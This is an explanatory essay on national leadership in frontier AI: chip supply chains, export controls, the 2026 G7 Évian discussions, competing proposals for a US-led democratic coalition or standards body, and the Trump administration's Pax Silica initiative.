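# National leadership in frontier AI and the politics of a Western AI coalition

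## What it means for a state to lead in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write software, analyse documents, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Other governments buy, regulate and worry about models built abroad.

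Since 2023 governments have increasingly treated a place at the frontier of AI as a form of national power. The leading state is the country whose companies and government hold the strongest position, currently the United States. Its lead is the distance between it and its nearest rival, measured in months of model capability or in computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a United Nations scientific panel showing that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. The political dispute is over what the leading state should do with its lead, and whether other states have any reason to help preserve it.

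### Models, compute and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer adjusts step by step during training. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take vast amounts of arithmetic. The computing power for this is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and work together by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Chips and the time to run them make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with known breakdowns, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

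Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it over the internet, so the developer can refuse a customer or switch the service off. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The difference matters for national policy because no government can recall a model that foreigners have already downloaded. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards, though they still need chips to run the model.

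Making those chips takes companies in several countries. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the chips that supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. All of these designers except Huawei rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC also packages each chip with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory from three suppliers. To etch the finest features on a chip, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Chipmaking also depends on minerals such as gallium and rare earths, most of which China refines.

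Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. For the minerals, the index uses countries' shares instead of individual suppliers' shares.

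| Step | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About a dozen developers | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | A few large platforms, mostly American | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | China | 6,241 |
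| Rare-earth processing | China | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | China | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | China | about 9,800 |

Model development, which gets the most public attention, is the least concentrated part of the industry. Further up the supply chain, Akimitsu argues that the danger is a cut-off in gallium rather than a price rise, since gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep increase would barely affect it. Akimitsu also finds that geographic concentration is lowest for gallium deposits and highest for refining, which suggests other countries could build their own capacity if they were willing to pay for it.

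The leading state does not own the whole AI supply chain. American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories and memory, and those factories depend on foreign machines and materials. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no actor is fully autonomous. This dependence is one reason the question of allies arises.

### Four things that people call leadership

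When politicians say that a country leads in AI, they may mean that its companies have the best models, that its people and businesses use AI most widely, that its products hold the largest share of the world market, or that it has the power to set norms for how states and developers should behave. A country can lead in one of these ways without leading in the others, and much of the argument about who is "winning" comes from people using different measures.

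The United States is the clearest case of a country that has the best AI models but not the widest use of them. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* ranks it first in the world in AI innovation and 21st in adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the figures behind the adoption rank: 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, which has no company at the frontier. By the second quarter, the Emirates had reached 73.3% and Singapore 64.3%, against 18.8% worldwide (Nam, 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). These figures measure the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI products, not the number of users, and working-age Americans who use AI still outnumber the whole population of the Emirates several times over.

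*2028* (2026), a policy essay by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses a similar division. It separates "intelligence" (who develops the most capable models) from domestic adoption and global distribution, and ranks intelligence first because Anthropic thinks capability drives the other two. Yet it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, since it competes with Chinese developers and is arguing for tighter controls on them, which perhaps makes the concession more telling. The essay's fourth front is resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. It does not list norms, and Anthropic expects the power to shape rules to follow from building the most advanced systems. That is open to dispute, since the European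 Union wrote a comprehensive AI law without having a developer at the frontier.

### What a government can do about it

Companies build frontier models, so a government that wants its country to lead has to influence those companies from outside. It has roughly six ways to do so.

Funding is the most familiar way for a government to influence AI development. The Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the US government subsidises chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022. Governments also have influence as customers. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Governments also grant or withhold permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and chips sit in warehouses when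 the grid cannot power them. Anthropic counts abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths.

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or model access to foreigners. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Several allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment. Even so, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

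Testing a model before release lets officials see what it can do while they can still act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency, has had evaluation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may also give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump disclaimed any licensing power. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only purpose the order gives for those 30 days is deciding whether a model falls under it, and that it is unclear whether the Center's testers will be involved.

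Diplomacy is the remaining lever, and the five positions differ most on it. A government can use it to win foreign buyers for its companies, persuade other states to match its export controls, or try to write rules that others will follow.

### Do states lead, or companies?

All this assumes that governments are in charge, which some observers doubt. In June 2026 France invited the heads of several AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, at Évian-les-Bains. Axios' *New global order* described the executives as "treated as peers" by the politicians. Sam Altman of OpenAI held bilateral meetings with heads of state. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang of Meta also posed for photographs with President Emmanuel Macron, sitting in the chair normally used by a visiting president or chancellor.

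Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at the London institute Chatham House, argues in a *Fortune* commentary that nation-states are no longer the main actors in great-power competition (*The table Carney wants a seat at?*, October 2026). Newman points to SpaceX's Starlink satellites in war zones, AI companies that now disrupt foreign cyber operations themselves, and Nvidia's market value, which is just below Germany's annual GDP.

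The last comparison, between market value and GDP, is weak because market value is a price for all of a company's future profits, GDP is one year's output, and neither measures the ability to compel anyone. Newman's own account also includes a counterexample, the Trump administration's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a clash over military use of its models. A stronger counterexample came on 12 June 2026, three days before the Évian summit opened, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*. Amodei met the G7 leaders while that order was in force. Altman told them that OpenAI is an American company under American law, and urged them not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

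The answer probably depends on the state. The US government can overrule an American developer when it chooses to. Governments such as Canada's or Kenya's have far less leverage over the same developer, so Newman's picture seems much closer to the truth for them.

### Middle powers and the kinds of coalition

States in that weaker position are middle powers, which have real economic or regulatory weight but no company at the AI frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of the term. The paper defines it by a state's place in the AI economy instead of its wealth, and so includes Kenya and Nigeria alongside richer countries. According to the paper, each of these states must govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax".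 France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, though outside estimates suggest they have too little compute to reach the frontier.

Many middle powers want AI sovereignty, the ability to obtain, run and govern AI without another state's permission. A common way to get some of it is to hedge, keeping ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on either. For example, a government hedges when it runs Chinese open-weight models on American chips in its data centres.

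A state could also join a coalition, a group of states that coordinate AI policy and give members benefits they withhold from others. People use the word loosely, and what members must do can differ greatly between similar-sounding proposals. In an alliance, such as NATO, states promise to support one another in a crisis. A supply-chain pact is narrower, with members cooperating over the inputs to an industry, as in Pax Silica, the non-binding American initiative for AI, chips and minerals. A standards forum produces common ways to test models or report accidents. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both asked for something like this at Évian, though Hassabis wanted it "U.S.-led" and Altman spoke of globally accepted standards. Since anyone can adopt a published standard, a forum may give its members so few exclusive benefits that it barely counts as a coalition.

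A joint development project requires much more of its members. They pool money, staff and equipment to build something together, as European states did with the particle physics laboratory CERN, and they have to agree on who controls the result. States create a treaty organisation by signing a founding agreement, and it has membership rules and usually a permanent staff. China chose this form for its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

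### The main events and the five positions

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain hold the second, in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **July 2025:** Premier Li Qiang proposes WAICO.
- **December 2025:** The United States launches Pax Silica.
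- **January 2026:** Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urges middle powers at Davos to get "at the table".
- **February 2026:** India hosts the summit series in New Delhi.
- **June 2026:** AI executives join the G7 leaders at Évian, and ten more partners sign up to Pax Silica.
- **July 2026:** All 193 UN member states meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.
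- **September 2026:** Trump receives President Xi Jinping at the White House.

There are five competing views on how countries should approach leadership in frontier AI. Supporters of a coalition of democracies want the United States and its allies to hold the lead together, so that authoritarian governments do not set the terms on which the world uses AI. Advocates of American primacy want the United States to stay ahead by building fast and selling its technology widely, with partners but without rules that bind it. A third group, whose best-known advocate is now Carney, thinks middle powers should combine their markets, money and talent because neither the United States nor China will look after their interests. China's government presents WAICO as a way to give every country, especially developing ones, access to AI and a say in its rules. A fifth group wants the United States and China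 to agree on limits whoever is ahead, because it believes the gravest dangers of advanced AI threaten both.

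## The case for a coalition of democracies led by the United States

The fullest recent argument for a coalition of democracies is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The essay deals mostly with American domestic law and turns to geopolitics in its last part. Anthropic had made much of the same case a month earlier in *2028*, with more detail on China and chips. The argument has four steps: AI will be the main source of national power, it could make repression permanent, democracies must therefore lead, and they will lead best by working together.

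### The four premises

Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of a country's military and economic strength. Models have improved predictably for over a decade as developers have trained them with more compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. If it holds for another year or two, he thinks the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that can do the work of a population of leading experts. He imagines 100 million of these AI experts, with, for example, ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. A state three years behind could then be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

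The argument depends on expert thinking being the scarce resource in war and industry, which is doubtful for some of the jobs on the list. Drones, for example, need factories, batteries and minerals as well as designers. But even a much weaker version of the premise would give governments reason to care who develops the most capable models first. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with sole use of such a model could have exploited flaws of the same kind.

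Dictators need police, soldiers and censors to carry out their orders, but these people are expensive and sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit on repression. Amodei's examples are an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders trained soldiers would be more likely to resist, and a surveillance system that works out the private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

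Xinjiang is good evidence that a government will use AI for repression when it can, but much weaker evidence that the result could be permanent. Amodei writes only "potentially permanent". The argument for permanence rests on a plausible mechanism, because no state has yet relied on automated enforcers.

From these two premises Amodei concludes that the world's most powerful countries should be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". He does not think elections are protection enough, so he wants the United States to ban fully autonomous weapons at home, make military AI accountable to courts and legislatures, and stop the bulk analysis of personal data bought from brokers. Anthropic expects that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape its rules, which also supports the case for democracies to lead.

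Amodei spends the least effort on the last premise, that democracies should act together. He says that common rules on AI risk would work better and burden companies less. The supply chain is a stronger reason, since American chip designers depend on Asian factories and Dutch machines, but it only explains why Washington needs a few particular allies. To justify a broad coalition that includes, say, Kenya or Chile, Amodei relies on what members would do for one another and on how the group would grow.

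### Six goals and a way to grow

Amodei gives the coalition six operating goals, beginning with the supply chain. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. He wants Washington to tighten its export controls, calls two bills then pending in Congress (MATCH and OVERWATCH) a good first step, and asks allies to consider similar measures. Other governments' help would be useful because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

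Members would also coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control. Regulators would learn from one another how to measure these dangers, companies would face compatible standards, and police and intelligence agencies would jointly track terrorists who try to misuse models. Members would use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI and its benefits faster among themselves. Amodei gives the example of a common approval process for drugs that AI helped to develop.

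Mutual defence is far more demanding. Countries would defend one another with AI and against it, which would require joint production of cyberdefences and drones, classified compute and shared intelligence. A group that did all this would be a military alliance, as NATO is. Rejecting AI-powered repression is in effect a condition of entry, since members would have to adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States. His sixth goal is macroeconomic cooperation. He expects AI to displace many workers, thinks a jobs crisis in one country can spread to its neighbours, and wants governments to coordinate their support for incomes and employment.

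Amodei insists that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, but this is in tension with the entry condition, a rule against AI repression. Someone would have to decide whether a member's police had broken that rule, and he names no body to do it, no voting rule and no procedure for expulsion. Which governments would qualify is also disputed.

He is clearer about how the coalition would expand. It starts with democracies that already share its values. Their pooled chips, models and defences make membership "more and more attractive", while countries outside are denied chips and become steadily worse off. Governments less sympathetic to the project then accept its standards to get in. Ideally the whole world joins. If it doesn't, the members are still in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes still committed to repression.

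Anthropic describes the same loop in *2028*. A large lead makes the United States and its allies better partners, new partners enlarge both the market for American AI and the group that sets norms, and the larger group strengthens the lead. *2028* imagines two versions of that year. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling and blocked "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and few countries outside a small group of autocracies buy Chinese ones. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only months behind, and data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba on older chips are winning customers across the Global South because they are cheap and good enough.

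The second scenario shows what could stop the loop. A country loses little by being excluded if it can get nearly the same thing from China, so the loop depends on a large lead over China. It also depends on members trusting that the leading state will not cut them off too.

Anthropic and Amodei also differ slightly in emphasis from the people in Washington who mainly want to sell American technology. Anthropic asks the government to promote exports of American AI, but Amodei objects to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy and compares it to nuclear weapons.

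### Where the idea came from

Three people from the American AI industry published versions of this argument in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June. He predicted that superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the US government would end up running the project to build it. He argued that a close group of democratic allies should take part in the project and that a wider group should receive some of the benefits.

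A month later, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led coalition against authoritarian AI. He proposed tighter security to protect the lead, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" on export controls and foreign investment, and new institutions to set norms (Fortune, 2024).

Amodei's first version came that October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", a term for a loose alliance. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build quickly and slow their rivals' access to chips. They would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that supported them. The 2026 essay keeps that structure and mainly adds the common rules on dangerous models and the economic cooperation, so members would also have obligations to one another, not only commitments to act against China.

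### The lunch at Évian

Heads of government heard the idea on 17 June 2026, at the G7 working lunch in Évian-les-Bains. Accounts of who said what come partly from briefings and partly from anonymous sources. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which relays CNBC's reporting, Amodei asked for international cooperation on structured access to frontier models and for trade in chips and critical components that excludes China. He also wanted countries to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

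Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for something narrower, "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community". Altman proposed an international forum to set testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. His colleague Chris Lehane then gave reporters a reason countries might take part, describing common standards as a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

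Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two people familiar with the talks. His answer was striking because he is the best-known advocate of middle powers acting together, but it was also cautious because it didn't commit Canada to following the United States. Days earlier, in CP24's *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to* (2026), he had spoken of sharing defences, setting common standards and not releasing dangerous models "before others are ready". Those aims don't require the kind of coalition Amodei describes.

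The US government's order of 12 June, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, overshadowed the meeting. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told POLITICO in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that nobody addressed it "head-on" at the lunch. But President Emmanuel Macron told reporters the order was "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026), and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, as Gabriel Stargardter reported in *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreign countries or companies use advanced American models, chiefly for cyberdefence.

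Nothing binding came of it. Macron announced a platform on which a few democracies would define standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. The leaders' texts, as quoted in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), include agreements to share data, impartial evaluations and common methods of assessing models, and to exchange information through the G7's existing group of cyber experts. The Next Web notes that the G7 has produced unenforceable AI principles and codes of conduct since 2023.

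Standards had the widest support at Évian and require the least of governments. Victor Riparbelli, head of the British company Synthesia, told POLITICO that they would be "the most realistic to agree on". There is no sign in these accounts that the leaders discussed mutual defence or a ban on AI repression, the two goals that would most clearly distinguish a coalition of democracies from an ordinary technical forum.

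### Four models for a standards body

If democracies agreed to set standards together, they would need an institution to do it. The three company leaders and Carney each used a different existing body as their model.

| Proposal | Model | Who would assess AI models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The government blocks or reverses a release |
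| Hassabis | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), among others | An international forum of officials and independent experts | Loss of access to frontier models |
| Carney | Financial Stability Board | Not specified | Not specified |

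Amodei's version is the strictest. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could stop a release, but only on those grounds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The framework also proposes a system that rates and assigns testers, so that developers can't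 choose lenient ones.

Hassabis proposes a gentler start in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July. He wants an AI equivalent of FINRA, the private body that American brokerage firms fund and that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The AI body would decide which models count as frontier by their scores on regularly updated tests. Developers would give it up to 30 days with each new model, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis expects industry to pay most of the cost because good testers and large-scale testing are expensive. He told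 Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

Both of these would begin as American regulators, and other countries would join later by adopting compatible rules, whereas Altman's forum would be international from the start. In a *Financial Times* article in early July, he proposed that it make AI available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited the IAEA as a precedent. It inspects civilian nuclear sites, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it while they were building up their arsenals. In 2024 Altman had wanted a coalition to keep authoritarian states behind. His 2026 proposal is still US-led, but it takes as its precedent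 a body to which rival states belonged.

According to The Logic, Lehane said that Carney likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there and then write them into their own national rules. The board does not license banks and cannot compel anyone. China is a member, so a close copy would not be limited to democracies, though The Logic reports that participants at the lunch talked about standards "between the democracies". The board has already taken up AI in a letter published in August, in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers about the cyber risks of frontier models (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

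Enforcement is the hardest problem for all four. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards have force because countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted in the financial markets. Altman's threat to withhold access could put similar pressure on governments that depend on American models, but it would do little to a Chinese developer that builds its own. Exclusion from the American market, as Hassabis proposes, would affect that developer only if it wanted American customers, and people elsewhere could still download its open-weight models.

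### Belfield's four institutions

All of these proposals leave companies to build the models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield also asked who should build them. He proposed four institutions that would reinforce one another, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join each.

1. National regulators require developers to report very large training runs, assess the risks beforehand, secure their data centres and submit the finished model to independent tests. The trigger is the amount of compute used in training, because officials can measure that before they know what the model can do.
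2. An International AI Agency harmonises these national rules and checks that countries follow them, as the IAEA does for nuclear safeguards. It also promotes research and shares benefits. Belfield thinks it would more likely consist of American allies than include China.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bars exports of large quantities of advanced chips to states that fail the agency's checks. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not simply stockpile them and leave.
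4. A US-led allied public-private partnership carries out the largest training runs itself.

The partnership would bring together the US government, democratic allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and some European Union members, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google and Anthropic. People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI". Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because CERN's particle physics has little military use and rival states can safely share it. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with a private contractor and several allies. The allies received different levels of technology and access depending on how much they paid.

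The partnership would grow in five phases. First, the members agree on funding and order the next generation of chips in advance, since the current generation will already be sold. Second, they build a computing cluster in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and train one frontier model as a pilot. Members use the model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country receive a copy of its weights. Third, if the pilot works, the members repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. Fourth, chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so that private developers either join or build smaller models. Fifth, the partnership shares some of its risk assessments with adversaries, and might even accept inspections, to convince them that it is not preparing a surprise attack.

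Belfield also explains why the United States should want allies, a question Amodei mostly skips. Allies could share costs that he expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also control chip factories, talent and cheap electricity that an American project would need, and could in principle withhold them or use them for a project of their own. Roosevelt's government hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, even from most of Congress, and Belfield thinks a project accountable to several governments would be safer and harder to misuse. He ranks an allied project above both a purely private and a purely American one on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility.

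These rankings are his own judgements, and he is frank about the drawbacks:

- Decisions by consensus or majority vote could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, and Washington may not want to share the benefits at all.
- Every additional partner is another opening for spies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.
- Strict security would mean vetting, travel limits and windowless offices, which would drive away staff and slow research. Secrecy can also stop people from questioning bad assumptions.
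- Perhaps four frontier projects would shrink to one. That concentrates power, adds bureaucracy and leaves less room for different approaches.
- China would probably see the partnership as a threat, as it does the export controls.
- The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield's answer to the first drawback weakens his main argument. To avoid gridlock, he expects the US government to make the decisions, consulting allies but giving them no formal vote. Yet the claims about safety and legitimacy depend on several governments having real influence. Allies' only leverage would be the threat to leave, which Belfield admits is weak for East Asian members because they rely on the United States for their defence. His cost argument also looks less pressing than in 2024, since companies have so far kept paying for frontier models themselves.

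### The interests of the people making the case

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all run companies that would gain from parts of their proposals. Tighter export controls hold back their Chinese competitors, a coalition that favours American AI gives them customers, and a single set of standards saves them from satisfying dozens of governments. Anthropic filed draft papers for a stock market listing the same month Amodei's essay appeared. Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Meta, called the standards proposal at Évian "obviously self-serving" but advised the G7 to accept an amended version.

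A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Mensch made a similar complaint about international competition after the lunch, telling POLITICO that the surest way for American companies to become "unassailable" abroad is "by owning the standards and enforcing them".

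The company leaders have replies. Amodei writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. Altman told the G7 that "no single lab should be making the decisions". As for the burden on small firms, Anthropic's framework applies only to companies above its revenue or spending thresholds, and Hassabis would exempt any model that is not at the frontier. Amodei also rejects the popular industry view that AI merely needs better marketing. He thinks that people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

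The exemptions protect small start-ups, but they help less once a challenger grows big enough to threaten the leaders, which is when regulatory capture would matter most. They also don't address Mensch's complaint, which is about which country writes the standards. However, Amodei is asking for a regulator that could block his own company's products, which suggests that profit is not his only motive.

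The case also has supporters with less to gain. Belfield reached a similar view of chips and allies while writing as an academic, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. But the partnership he proposed could eventually leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google unable to train a frontier model outside it, and none of the proposals their leaders published in 2026 goes that far.

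## The case for American primacy

Like Amodei, the Trump administration wants the United States to lead and wants partners, but it asks different things of them. Amodei would have members accept common safety rules and limits on using AI for repression. The administration mostly wants other countries to supply minerals, machines and memory chips, buy American chips and models, and keep regulation light. It offers them American technology in return, and avoids commitments that would restrict what the United States can do.

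### Innovation, energy and exports

*America's AI Action Plan*, which President Trump presented in a speech on 23 July 2025, describes the United States as the current leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and proposes to turn that advantage into "an enduring global alliance". The White House's *AI Action Plan* page gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The ecosystem includes the models, the chips they run on and the companies that build products on both.

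Anthropic puts the most capable models first and expects influence abroad to follow. In the White House's view, a country could have the best models and still lose if the rest of the world settled on another country's chips and software. That argument is more convincing for chips than for models, because moving years of code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is expensive, while a company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a rival's fairly quickly.

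Most of the plan concerns the United States itself. The law firm Davis Polk, in *America's AI Action Plan*, counts over 100 federal policy actions, of which only about 16 deal with diplomacy and security. The rest mainly follow from a belief that private companies will innovate if the government doesn't hinder them. Trump wants agencies to remove rules that slow AI development and speed up permits for data centres and power supplies.

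The administration applies the same reasoning to foreign rules. Companies prefer to build one version of a product, so a strict law in one large market can affect what they sell everywhere. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, promised that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", as quoted in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. American officials still intend to take part in those bodies, since one of the plan's aims is to counter Chinese influence in them.

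On the day of the speech, Trump also signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program to promote exports of American AI. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages, or "stacks", of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications for work such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it would like. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and other finance, provided they comply with export controls.

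A package appeals to a government that has money for AI but no engineers to assemble the parts. It also commits the buyer to American suppliers at several layers, which is much of its purpose. The plan offers the stack to all countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and it doesn't require them to be democracies. It also calls for penalties if an ally's companies step in to sell China what American companies may not. These are tariffs or the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

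In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the later promise to give partners the "full stack" a reversal, and notes that it had no licensing requirements yet.

### How Pax Silica works

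The administration's main project with other governments is Pax Silica, which Helberg designed and runs from the State Department. The name combines the Latin word for peace with the mineral used to make silicon. The project's three texts cover different subjects and have different signatories, and news reports sometimes confuse them.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
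| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, research, investment and exports |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is the first and broadest of the texts. Its signatories encourage one another to work together on energy, mineral refining, transport, advanced manufacturing, chips, networks, frontier models and software. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own laws on sensitive technology. They also say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole stack. The signatories state only what they believe, seek, encourage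 and intend, and they create no secretariat, budget, voting rule or penalty.

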